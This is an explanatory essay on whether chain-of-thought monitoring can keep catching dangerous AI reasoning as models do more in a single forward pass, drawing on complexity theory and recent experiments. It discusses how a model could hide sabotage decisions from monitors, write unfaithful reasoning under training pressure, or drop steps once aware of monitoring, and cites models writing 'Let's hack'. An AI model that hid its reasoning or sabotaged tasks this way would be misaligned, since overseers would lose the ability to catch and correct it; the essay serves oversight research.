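# How much language models can reason in a single forward pass, and whether supervising written reasoning will stay enough

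## Why a model may need to write its reasoning down

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text one small piece at a time. The leading ones now write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. It started as a way to get better answers and has also become a safety tool, because people can read it. When a model works out how to cheat on a test or get around a restriction, the plan often appears in the chain of thought in plain words.

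How far overseers can rely on written reasoning depends on how much a model can work out without writing. A model produces each piece of text in one run through its network, called a forward pass, which has room for only so many steps of computation in a row. If planning a serious harm takes more steps than that, the model has to write some of the plan down, where overseers can look for it, but if the whole plan fits in a single pass, they cannot count on seeing any of it. The limit could shift because ordinary models get more done in one pass, or because developers change the design so that a pass runs longer or something other than words goes from one pass to the next.

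### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go up through a stack of layers. (Engineers also call a layer a "transformer block", as Raschka does in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.) Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which each layer has two main steps. The attention step brings information to each position in the text from earlier positions. At the word "it", for example, attention can fetch what the layers below have computed at the noun that "it" stands for. The feedforward step then transforms the numbers at each position separately, and the updated lists go to the layer above.

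After the top layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. That is a forward pass: one run from the first layer to the last, and one new token at the end of it. To get another token, the software appends the new one to the text and runs the network again. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) writes the loop as a recursion. With $x$ for the prompt and $f_k(x)$ for the whole text after $k$ passes,

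$$f_0(x) = x, \qquad f_{k+1}(x) = f_k(x) \cdot \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{TF}(f_k(x)))$$

where TF is the stack of layers, Dec is the choice of a token, and the dot means "append".

A chain of thought uses this loop. In Raschka's example, a model has to find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It writes down 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and tries 3 and 7. Each failed attempt stays in the text, so the next pass can start from it. A strong model could presumably solve this puzzle straight away, but it could not do the same with a long enough puzzle because of how its layers connect.

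### Why a late result needs a token to get back down

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a drawing of a three-layer transformer to explain why a model may need to write its reasoning down. Suppose a user asks such a model for a sum and then for something that depends on the sum. The sum is ready only in layer 3, but the weights for the next operation are in layer 1, which has already finished at this position. Layer 1 runs again at the next position, but its only inputs there are the tokens. Layer 2 gets what layer 1 computed, at this position and earlier ones, and layer 3 gets what layer 2 computed, but no connection leads from layer 3 back to any layer. The sum can therefore reach layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token, which the software adds to the end of the text that layer 1 reads on the next pass.

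A model keeps the results of its internal computation, as well as the text, when it produces a token. In a model with 60 layers, whatever layer 30 computes at one position is available to layer 31 at every later position, even if the model hasn't written it down. But each such transfer moves the result up a layer, so after at most 60 transfers it reaches the top and can only be passed on as a token.

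*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases its case on this fact. It is a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Its first figure shows the routes that information can take through the network, and highlights two points connected only by a route that goes out through a written token and back in at the bottom. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) redraws the figure and states the rule by direction. Information on a path that nobody can read moves up through the layers or to the right along the text, and it can come back down only through the chain of thought.

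A model with 60 layers can run at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it produces its next token. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it takes each one back in as input, so the longest possible chain is 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 layers. No real chain of thought gets near that figure, because each token would have to depend on the one before it in a way that mattered, and much of written English only links ideas together.

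A token also carries much less information than the model's internal state. In one model design that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, each position holds a list of 2,048 numbers, while the output token is one choice among 151,936, or about 17 bits of information. That is enough to pass on a digit or a word, but not everything the model computed to reach it.

Sixty layers don't amount to 60 steps of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what should count as a layer, and that an attention layer arguably involves more sequential work than a plain linear one. They instead count elementary operations, such as addition or multiplication, and estimate that one pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, performs at most 11,662 of them in sequence. This count doesn't measure how much reasoning fits into a pass either, because a single addition is much less than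 a step of reasoning.

He and colleagues measured something closer to that by training small transformers on a task that amounts to tracking an object's orientation through repeated turns. Without writing anything down, a two-layer model kept track for about 8 turns, a four-layer model for about 30, and an eight-layer model for about 110. All three tracked many more turns than they had layers, presumably because a layer can combine several turns in parallel. All three also eventually lost track, and the paper's theorems imply that any model with a fixed number of layers will do so at some point on this task. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result after every turn were right at every length tested, up to 128 turns.

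### Supervising the steps

When a model writes down its reasoning, people can grade each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI did this for mathematics, using 800,000 human labels that marked individual steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They call this approach process supervision, in contrast to outcome supervision, which judges only the final result. A grader trained with process supervision found correct solutions to 78% of a sample of problems from the MATH benchmark, more than a grader trained on outcomes did. The researchers also saw a safety advantage, since process supervision directly rewards a model for following a line of reasoning that people have endorsed.

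Written reasoning now helps catch bad intentions as well as algebra mistakes. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the monitor is typically another frontier model, and it reviews both an AI agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them. Korbak and colleagues give examples from earlier research in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

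A grader that scores a solution in one forward pass is limited for the same reason as the model, so it can check a step only if the step follows from the earlier ones by a short computation. If a written solution skips a long serial computation, He and colleagues conclude, such a grader would have to redo that computation to check whether the step was sound. Step supervision therefore depends on the model writing in small steps, and a model that can do more reasoning between written steps gives the grader less to check.

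Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the chain of thought may make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions, because a model under pressure to produce acceptable reasoning may learn to write acceptable text that doesn't reflect its actual reasoning. But they find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of this training could make models substantially safer, and they would like to see more research on this trade-off.

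### The readable-thinking argument

The case for relying on written reasoning is easiest to test when its premises stand apart:

1. The most severe harms require extended reasoning, in which each step builds on earlier ones.
2. That reasoning is too long for a single forward pass.
3. In a transformer, reasoning too long for a single pass has to go through written tokens.
4. Overseers can understand those tokens, and the dangerous part of the reasoning is among them.
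5. A monitor that goes through the tokens notices the dangerous part in time to act.

If all five hold, a model cannot bring about the most severe harms without giving its overseers a chance to stop it.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out a similar chain of five conditions: the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, it is in readable language, it matches the computation the model performed, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and all this adds something to watching the model's actions alone. They put necessity into a single condition, but it has three parts that can fail for different reasons. Whether severe harm takes long reasoning depends on what the world is like and on how much access people give these systems. Whether the reasoning is too long for one pass depends on the model, and the answer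 can change with the next release. Whether long reasoning must pass through text depends on the architecture. It must in the standard transformer, but this is less true of looped models, which apply the same layers several times before they produce a token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, discusses a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model.

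Korbak and colleagues summarize most of the argument in what they call the externalized reasoning property. When a task is hard enough, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory for intermediate results, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. This is because models learn first from an enormous amount of human text, so they tend to use words in their reasoning roughly as people do, although nothing in the architecture forces them to. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues believed that the AI systems of the time had this property.

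The property guarantees that some of the reasoning behind a hard task is in the text, but not that the incriminating part is, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A model working on a large program might need thousands of tokens for legitimate engineering work and only a single pass to decide where to leave a weakness. The chain of thought would be necessary, but a monitor would find nothing wrong with it. The argument works only if the *dangerous* part of the reasoning is too long for one pass, which is a stronger claim than that the task as a whole is. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the general point in its title and proposes levels of necessity instead of a yes-or-no distinction.

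Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between a model that needs to think aloud, because it cannot do the task otherwise, and one that merely tends to, although it could do the task silently. For example, a model that writes "Let's hack" before an easy hack probably didn't need to write it. Written reasoning can expose misbehaviour in either case, and Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the monitoring success so far comes from each.

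The difference between needing to write reasoning down and merely tending to matters because a tendency can disappear more easily. Korbak and colleagues mention two ways this could happen: a model might become aware that someone monitors its reasoning, or developers might penalise long chains of thought to save money and so teach the model to leave steps out. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore much less reassuring on a task the model could have done without one. Korbak and colleagues say in their limitations section that monitoring on such tasks can catch some misbehaviour but does not by itself give strong evidence of safety.

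The same section warns that some dangerous tasks may not take much reasoning, and that fewer tasks will have the externalized reasoning property as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations (the numbers inside the network). Models can already do more without written reasoning than when that section was written. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the set of tasks the model can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded" (quoted in Davies and Bearman).

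### A safety case in two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns the argument into something a developer could try to demonstrate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will probably not cause a catastrophe. Developers have mostly argued that their models could not cause one even if they tried. That claim gets harder to defend as models improve, so Schulz proposes limiting it to what the model can do without its chain of thought.

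To make the case, the developer shows first that the model cannot cause a catastrophe unless it uses written reasoning to keep track of its steps, and second that a monitor would notice if the model reasoned in writing towards one. How much a model can do in a single pass bears on the first claim, which is the subject from here on.

Schulz draws on a distinction by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind between chain of thought as computation, where the answer depends on the text, and chain of thought as rationalization, where the model could have reached the answer without the text and may have justified it afterwards. Rationalization is poor evidence of how the model reasoned. Schulz therefore restricts the case to harms that the model cannot manage without writing, which ensures that the text is part of the computation.

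The case therefore requires less than it seems to. The chain of thought doesn't have to be complete or even honest. Irrelevant remarks don't weaken the case, and neither does silent reasoning, as long as tests for dangerous capabilities, run with written reasoning turned off, show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through silent reasoning alone.

Much therefore depends on those tests, but in 2025 Schulz offered a judgement rather than results, writing that tasks like building a bioweapon or escaping from a server likely cannot be accomplished "in a single forward pass". This is almost certainly true in the literal sense, since a single pass yields a single token. The more serious question is whether a model could accomplish such tasks by acting without reasoning between actions. Such a model still runs one pass for every token of every command it sends, and later passes can build on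 the text of those commands, so its actions can partly serve as a scratchpad. An overseer can see the commands, but they reveal less about the model's purpose than a written plan would. Schulz's argument also covers only harms that leave readable reasoning behind, and Schulz accepts that a separate argument is needed if a model could cause a catastrophe without any.

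## The case that hard thinking will stay in writing

Schulz's judgement that a model can't bring about a catastrophe without written reasoning may hold only for the models of 2025. A stronger version concerns the transformer design itself, so it would apply to later transformers too. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, while some problems need more steps as they get larger, with each step depending on earlier ones. So every transformer has problems that it can solve only by writing down intermediate results, however long its developers train it. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have proved a good part of this, though some of the proofs rest on conjectures.

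### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists prove such limits by comparing the network to a circuit, which passes a string of zeros and ones through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all of its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so the number of steps that must happen one after another is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is called the circuit's depth.

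The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth. A gate may have any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow with the input length $n$ as fast as any polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$, but the number of layers must stay the same however long the input is.

A forward pass falls within TC0 because a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic in each layer, which consists of multiplying numbers, adding up long lists of them and dividing, for every position in the text at once. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole circuit has a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, proved this for networks that add up a list exactly and round only the total, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition.

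Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) took the rounding into account in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that the TC0 limit still holds if the network uses fixed-point numbers whose number of digits grows with the logarithm of the input length, but left the question open for floating-point numbers of that precision. Real networks use a constant number of bits, typically 16 or 32, and for these the limit is tighter. A single pass can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (the parity problem), and the proof of this doesn't depend on any conjecture.

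Making the network bigger or more efficient in other ways doesn't by itself add to the depth of its computation. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Oracle, reviews the main recent engineering advances. Mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, allow models with trillions of parameters, and newer forms of attention reduce the computation needed for long inputs.

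The survey goes too far, however, when it lists multi-digit addition among the tasks that a transformer of fixed depth can't do. As Li and colleagues note, even adding $n$ numbers of $n$ digits each is in TC0. People add column by column and carry as they go, but a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel. So a task that looks serial because people do it step by step can still have a shallow solution.

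### Following a shuffled list

A problem that does seem to need more and more depth is following a chain of pointers. Suppose a prompt contains these ten, in random order:

5 → 9, 1 → 8, 2 → 11, 12 → 6, 7 → 2, 10 → 1, 9 → 4, 3 → 10, 11 → 5, 8 → 12

The question is whether a chain of pointers starting at 7 ends at 4 or 6. Looking up 7 gives 2, looking up 2 gives 11, and the next three lookups give 5, 9 and 4. These five lookups have to be done in order, because you don't know to look up 2 until you know that 7 points to it. Working backward from the possible answers doesn't help at first, because 9 → 4 and 12 → 6 look equally promising until you have traced one of them back.

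Someone who could work on all ten pointers at once would need fewer rounds. In the first round, they would work out where every number leads after two steps. For example, 7 leads to 11, and 11 leads to 9. In the second round, they would combine these to get four steps, from 7 to 9, and in the third they would add the last step, from 9 to 4. Doubling the steps this way, they could follow a chain of 1,000 steps in about ten rounds, which is one reason why a modest number of layers can do a lot on inputs of limited size. But longer chains still need more rounds, and a trained model has a fixed number of layers.

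Theorists think no method can follow chains of every length in a fixed number of rounds, but they can't prove it. Following pointers is a simple case of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point in a network to another. Connectivity is outside TC0 if TC0 doesn't contain all of L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory (an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length).

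Tracking a changing state is hard in a similar way. One example is deciding whether a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups returns every cup to where it started. Barrington proved in 1986 that this is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as theorists widely believe, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through arbitrarily many rearrangements in a single pass.

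These conjectures may be wrong, as other widely shared beliefs in this field have been. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis set a minimum time for solving a famous logic problem, and researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. The limits on transformers don't depend on it, but they depend on conjectures of the same general type. A month later Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow writes that this doesn't give theorists a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. TC0 and NC1 are two of those classes.

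If someone proved that TC0 and NC1 are equal, a fixed number of layers would be enough for the cups problem. But the network might have to be impractically wide, because its size can be any polynomial, even $n^{100}$. The parity limit for constant-precision networks would still hold.

### How writing gets around the limit

With a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can do far more. Li and colleagues proved that if a circuit with $T$ gates can solve a problem, then a constant-depth transformer can solve it with about $T$ written steps. In their notation,

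$$\mathrm{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the class of problems that circuits with on the order of $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side is the class that constant-depth transformers can solve with on the order of $T(n)$ written tokens, a list of roughly $\log n$ numbers at each position, and constant precision.

In the proof, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time. Suppose a circuit computes "NOT the first input, AND the second", and the inputs are 0 and 1. The model first writes 1, which is NOT 0. At the next position, attention fetches this 1 and the second input, the feedforward step computes 1 AND 1, and the model writes 1 again. Each token needs only a shallow computation because the earlier results it depends on are already in the text. In the pointer example, the model would write 2, 11, 5, 9 and 4, with at most one lookup per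 token.

If the number of written steps can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the transformer can solve everything that polynomial-size circuits can, including every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Li and colleagues prove this by allowing a different network for each input length and storing the circuit's layout in the network's position encodings (the numbers that mark each token's position), so their result shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them.

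They also trained small transformers on four tasks, three of which theorists believe to be inherently serial: combining rearrangements of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a random circuit. On the rearrangement task, models that didn't write out their steps mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing. The fourth task, adding numbers modulo 7, is easy to do in parallel, and shallow models could do it for moderately long sequences without writing out their steps.

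On serial tasks, a chain of thought helps because the model's intermediate results are fed back in, not merely because they give it more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training some models to predict the intermediate results at each position without ever getting them back as text. These models did better than those trained only on final answers, but on the serial tasks, the models that wrote their steps did better still, by a huge margin when they had few layers.

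The same argument explains an older result from Wei and colleagues (2022). A model that had to output a row of dots in place of written reasoning did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it extra positions at which to compute, but they didn't bring any intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

### Short notes and many short chains

How much the model has to write matters for oversight, because a monitor could easily miss a few cryptic tokens. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer stays within TC0, or within AC0 if its precision is constant, when the number of steps it writes grows only logarithmically with the input length.

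To see why, suppose the model can write $T$ tokens, each a 0 or a 1, so there are $2^T$ possible notes. A circuit can contain a separate copy of the network for each possible note, run all the copies in parallel, and keep the answer from the copy whose note matches what the network would actually have written. This makes the circuit much wider but only slightly deeper. If $T = \log_2 n$, the circuit needs only $n$ copies and stays within the permitted size. For an input of a million bits, this covers notes of about 20 bits. A note of 1,000 bits would need $2^{1000}$ copies, too many for any circuit of reasonable size.

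Short notes can still help a particular model, because the circuit that does without them is far wider than the model. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues describe the gains from logarithmically many steps as modest. But with a number of steps proportional to the input length, a model can do every task that a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do in one reading, such as tracking the five cups. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a matching result for parity, showing that an attention-only model with constant precision needs a scratchpad whose length is polynomial in the input length.

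Another way to avoid a long chain of thought would be to run the model many times, with a few written steps each time, and take a vote. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied this on a version of the pointer problem in which a starting point connects to exactly one of two possible ends. Assuming TC0 doesn't contain L, they proved that one chain of polynomial length can always find the right end, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin flip. The vote doesn't help because a majority gate can count the votes, so voting adds only one more layer to a circuit whose depth is still fixed.

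That theorem covers only chains of constant length. For longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each step of reasoning looks up the neighbours of one point. With two separate paths of length $L$ and randomly numbered points, $L-1$ lookups always give the right answer, while $(L-2)/2$ or fewer give exactly a 50% chance of being right. So 99 lookups are enough for paths of length 100, but 49 are no better than guessing. They assume, on grounds they call heuristic, that a transformer's written steps work roughly like such lookups.

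They also looked at "bridge" graphs, where a traveller passes a series of $d$ junctions and two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of length $l$ and one twice as long. The traveller can't tell which is shorter, so a guess costs $1.5\,l$ on average. If the budget of lookups is a fraction $\delta$ below the average for the whole trip, the chance of a right answer is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{3}{4}\,\delta^2 d\right)$$

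With 400 junctions and a budget 20% too small, the advantage over a coin flip is at most about six in a million, so a vote would need an enormous number of runs to use it. But a budget slightly above $2ld$ lookups is almost always enough. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a small transformer and with an open reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In some ranges, making up for a slightly shorter chain of thought took many more parallel attempts.

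The parallel attempts in these results are independent. A team of AI agents that exchange messages could solve the problem, because each agent could continue from where another stopped. But the messages would then be the chain of thought, and a monitor could read them.

### From the theorems to dangerous plans

The readable-thinking argument assumes that the reasoning behind severe harms is too long for a single pass. Theorems about cups and pointers support this only with further assumptions, the weakest of which may be the one about length. The theorems imply that each network fails beyond some input length, but they don't specify that length. Such a limit may matter little in practice. For example, a constant-precision transformer can't compute parity on long enough inputs, but Li and colleagues report that a single layer was sufficient in experiments.

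The number of layers is also fixed only for a given model. Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity (2025) uses TC0 as a rough theoretical model for neural networks, with the learned weights as the circuit. A developer who trains a larger network gets a new circuit and can make it deeper. The theorems still apply to that circuit, but it may solve larger problems before it fails.

Defenders of the view can answer that it is easier to get a model to write more than to give it more layers. To double the number of layers, a developer has to train a new model that takes longer over every token, while an existing model can write twice as much without retraining. As tasks get longer, most of the extra serial work should then end up in the text. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw something like this when they used reinforcement learning to reward transformers for solving connectivity problems,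 and the chains of thought gradually got longer. This answer depends on developers choosing to keep using text for serial work, which is not guaranteed.

A second gap is that a problem counts as outside TC0 if no fixed-depth circuit gets *every* case right, but someone planning sabotage might settle for a plan that works 70% of the time. Partial effort doesn't help on some serial problems. With the two paths, for example, doing half the lookups is no better than doing none. Partial effort is probably more useful in planning, since a rough guess about how a guard will react can help even if it is sometimes wrong.

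Small errors can also build up when a model reasons silently. Yuan and colleagues bound the error after $k$ steps by $L^k\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of one step and $L$ is a number above 1. With $L = 2$, the bound grows about a thousandfold over ten steps, though the actual error may grow much less. Writing offers some protection because the software has to pick a definite token, so a slightly inaccurate internal representation of 7 goes back into the network as an exact 7.

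The theorems also don't show whether harmful plans resemble the hard problems. Mirtaheri and colleagues numbered the points at random and shuffled the list to remove any shortcuts, but real plans have many. A model that has read many descriptions of a procedure can recall it without deriving each step, and many plans are closer to a checklist, whose items don't depend on each other, than to a chain of pointers. The best reply is that the most severe harms would involve new situations and opponents who respond, so a planner would have to work out what the opponents would do, what to do next, and so on. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that complexity theory can't support or refute.

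Even where a model has to write, the theorems don't require it to write anything people can understand. In Li and colleagues' construction, the chain of thought is a string of gate values that a reader would need the circuit diagram to interpret. For readability, the view relies on Korbak and colleagues' point that models learn from human text and so tend to reason in ordinary words.

The theorems also apply only to a task as a whole. Its dangerous part, such as choosing where to leave a weakness in a large program, may still fit into a single pass. Sometimes a monitor could catch the deception anyway. If a model follows 1,000 pointers correctly in writing and then names the wrong endpoint, the monitor can see that the written steps lead to a different answer.

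The clearest support for this view is that trained models usually fall well short of the best possible setting of their weights, while the theorems limit every possible setting. Without writing, Li and colleagues' small models were often at chance, and larger models have often failed at questions that chain only two facts. The practical limit on silent reasoning may therefore be much lower than the theoretical one. But better training can raise the practical limit while leaving it far below the theoretical one, so the theorems don't guarantee that it will stay low.

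## The case that one pass will come to hold enough

The opposite view starts from the same theorems, which only rule out single-pass solutions for inputs beyond some length. Real plans have a limited length, so a network might be deep enough for every plan that overseers need to worry about. The need for written reasoning would then fade as developers add layers and as training builds into the weights what models now have to work out in text.

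### How far a given number of layers reaches

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the size of problem a model can handle grows exponentially with its number of layers. This growth comes from the doubling trick that also shortens the pointer problem.

Suppose one instruction swaps the first and second of the five cups, and the next swaps the second and third. Together they amount to a single rearrangement, in which the first cup moves to third place and the second and third cups each move up one. The network can combine the two instructions without first working out where earlier instructions left the cups. It can therefore merge eight instructions in adjacent pairs, all at once, which leaves four rearrangements. A second round leaves two, and a third leaves one. With the same method, 1,024 instructions take only ten rounds.

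The same method works for every other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading. Theorists call these tasks regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough for strings of length $n$. Doubling the length adds one round, which requires four more layers.

For graph connectivity, the network keeps a record for every pair of points. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a route of at most $2^\ell$ steps leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

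$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

A route of up to eight steps exists if some midpoint $k$ splits it into two routes of up to four. One layer tests all the midpoints and another collects the results, so each round takes two layers. Including the preparation and the final lookup, checking for a route in a graph with $n$ points takes $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers.

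Merrill and Sabharwal apply these formulas to models of familiar sizes. A network with 32 layers, like Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model, could recognise regular languages for strings up to length 107 and solve connectivity for graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, those limits rise to 440,000 and 2.1 billion. The string lengths ignore the rounding up in the formula, which would reduce them to 64 and about 262,000. With or without rounding, the 48 extra layers let the string length double about 12 times, while the graph size doubles 24 times.

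The connectivity figures leave out the $n^3$ filler tokens that the proof adds to give the network room to test the midpoints. These tokens are blanks, like the dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The proof needs about 2 million of them for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion points, so no one could ever run the larger computation. Some of the attention in the proof also looks forward in the text, while ordinary language models only look back. The result for regular languages requires neither filler tokens nor forward-looking attention.

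Doubling also requires a problem that breaks into pieces the network can merge before the results of earlier pieces are available. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that many problems probably don't break up this way, such as evaluating a circuit or working out what follows from if-then rules with several conditions each. A network whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length could solve these only if every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time had a very fast parallel solution, which theorists doubt. The argument about length is therefore strong for plans that resemble a chain and weaker for plans in which each step depends on several others.

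### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal built the weights behind these figures by hand, and training might not find them. So they also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cups task, using 100 million sequences. For each depth, they recorded the longest list of instructions that the best network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. That length doubled with every 4.8 extra layers, close to the four in the proof. Based on their fitted line, a 6-layer network can follow about 23 instructions and a 24-layer network about 310.

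So training can find something like the doubling trick, at least under favourable conditions. These networks were trained only on this task, and they were given the correct arrangement of the cups after every instruction as well as at the end, which few real tasks can provide.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied a harder problem, the if-then rules that probably have no general shortcut. A puzzle might give A and B as facts, with the rules "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D", and ask whether D follows, which it does after two steps. They trained small networks with 8 to 128 layers on randomly generated puzzles that took up to six steps and had up to 30 propositions. Each network learned to answer both immediately and after writing out a proof. They then tested the networks on puzzles that took up to 12 steps, and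 on a different type of puzzle in which distracting rules hide a layered chain of deductions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the unfamiliar type of puzzle with up to 30 propositions. Guessing would get 50%.

| Layers | Up to 6 steps, silent | Up to 6 steps, written | 7 to 12 steps, silent | 7 to 12 steps, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
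| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

On puzzles as deep as those in training, writing out the reasoning changed the accuracy of networks with 48 or more layers by no more than one percentage point, at every number of steps. On deeper puzzles, writing helped even the 128-layer network. The one exception was on larger puzzles of the familiar type, where the 128-layer network got 88.9% right without writing and 81.0% with it. Small networks also make mistakes in long proofs.

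Without written steps, though, closing the gap on the unfamiliar type of puzzle took 48 layers, while a network that applied one round of rules per layer would need only about six for a six-step puzzle. Vompa and Tammet say they can't fully explain this, but they found signs of two strategies inside an eight-layer network. When every rule had a single condition, the number of layers needed before the answer was readable from the network's internal state was usually about $\log_2$ of the number of steps, as it would be if the network merged "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". When every rule had three conditions, the answer appeared only after about as many layers as there were steps. Merged rules would keep growing in that case, because each condition may depend on three more.

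Extra layers helped only when the networks also learned to write proofs. When Vompa and Tammet trained networks on answers alone, the 8-layer network got 65.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles right, the 16-layer one 53.9% and the 32-layer one 61.6%. The networks couldn't draw on the text of the proofs when they answered silently, so learning to write proofs apparently taught them a procedure that they could carry out internally.

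This is evidence against the view that silent and written reasoning will stay separate skills. The networks also had help that ordinary language models lack, such as labels marking each token as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. But a developer could copy the training responsible for the result with almost any model, because mixing separate examples of direct answers and written proofs worked about as well as Vompa and Tammet's special format.

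Ordinary training had not produced this ability in the open models of about 30 billion parameters that Vompa and Tammet tested. When asked for only the answer, these models did no better than a coin flip on puzzles of the unfamiliar type that took two or more steps. One of them, Qwen 3, got more than 90% right when it could write out its reasoning.

### Moving written steps into the weights

Written reasoning can also be a temporary support that training gradually removes. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write out its working when multiplying. For 12 times 34, it learned to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples, trained the model further, deleted the next token, and so on until only the question and the answer were left.

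*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT: Learning to Internalize CoT Step by Step* (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 12 layers, to multiply using written steps, then gradually deleted those steps during training. By the end, the model could multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps, which had previously taken 246 tokens. The same model trained only on questions and answers got none of these problems right, and only 29% of four-digit ones. A slightly older method, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict the internal states of a model that had learned to write its steps. It reached only 10% on five-digit multiplication, compared with 95% for gradual deletion. Better training therefore made a large difference to what the same 12 layers could do.

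The model spreads the work over up to 18 passes rather than doing 246 steps in one. It still writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the last, and can use the digits it has already written to work out the carries. Multiplication is also in TC0, because it amounts to adding up a few shifted numbers, so most of the 246 tokens recorded work that could have happened in parallel. A long chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model needs one, and an overseer who judges by length will overestimate how much reasoning has to stay in writing.

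Gradual deletion also has practical limits. Deng and colleagues couldn't remove all the working for eleven-digit numbers. Training collapsed when they deleted tokens twice as fast, and of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other never recovered. Because the model needs more training after each deletion, the total training required grows with the length of the reasoning. Removing a chain of thought with thousands of tokens this way would take a very large amount of compute.

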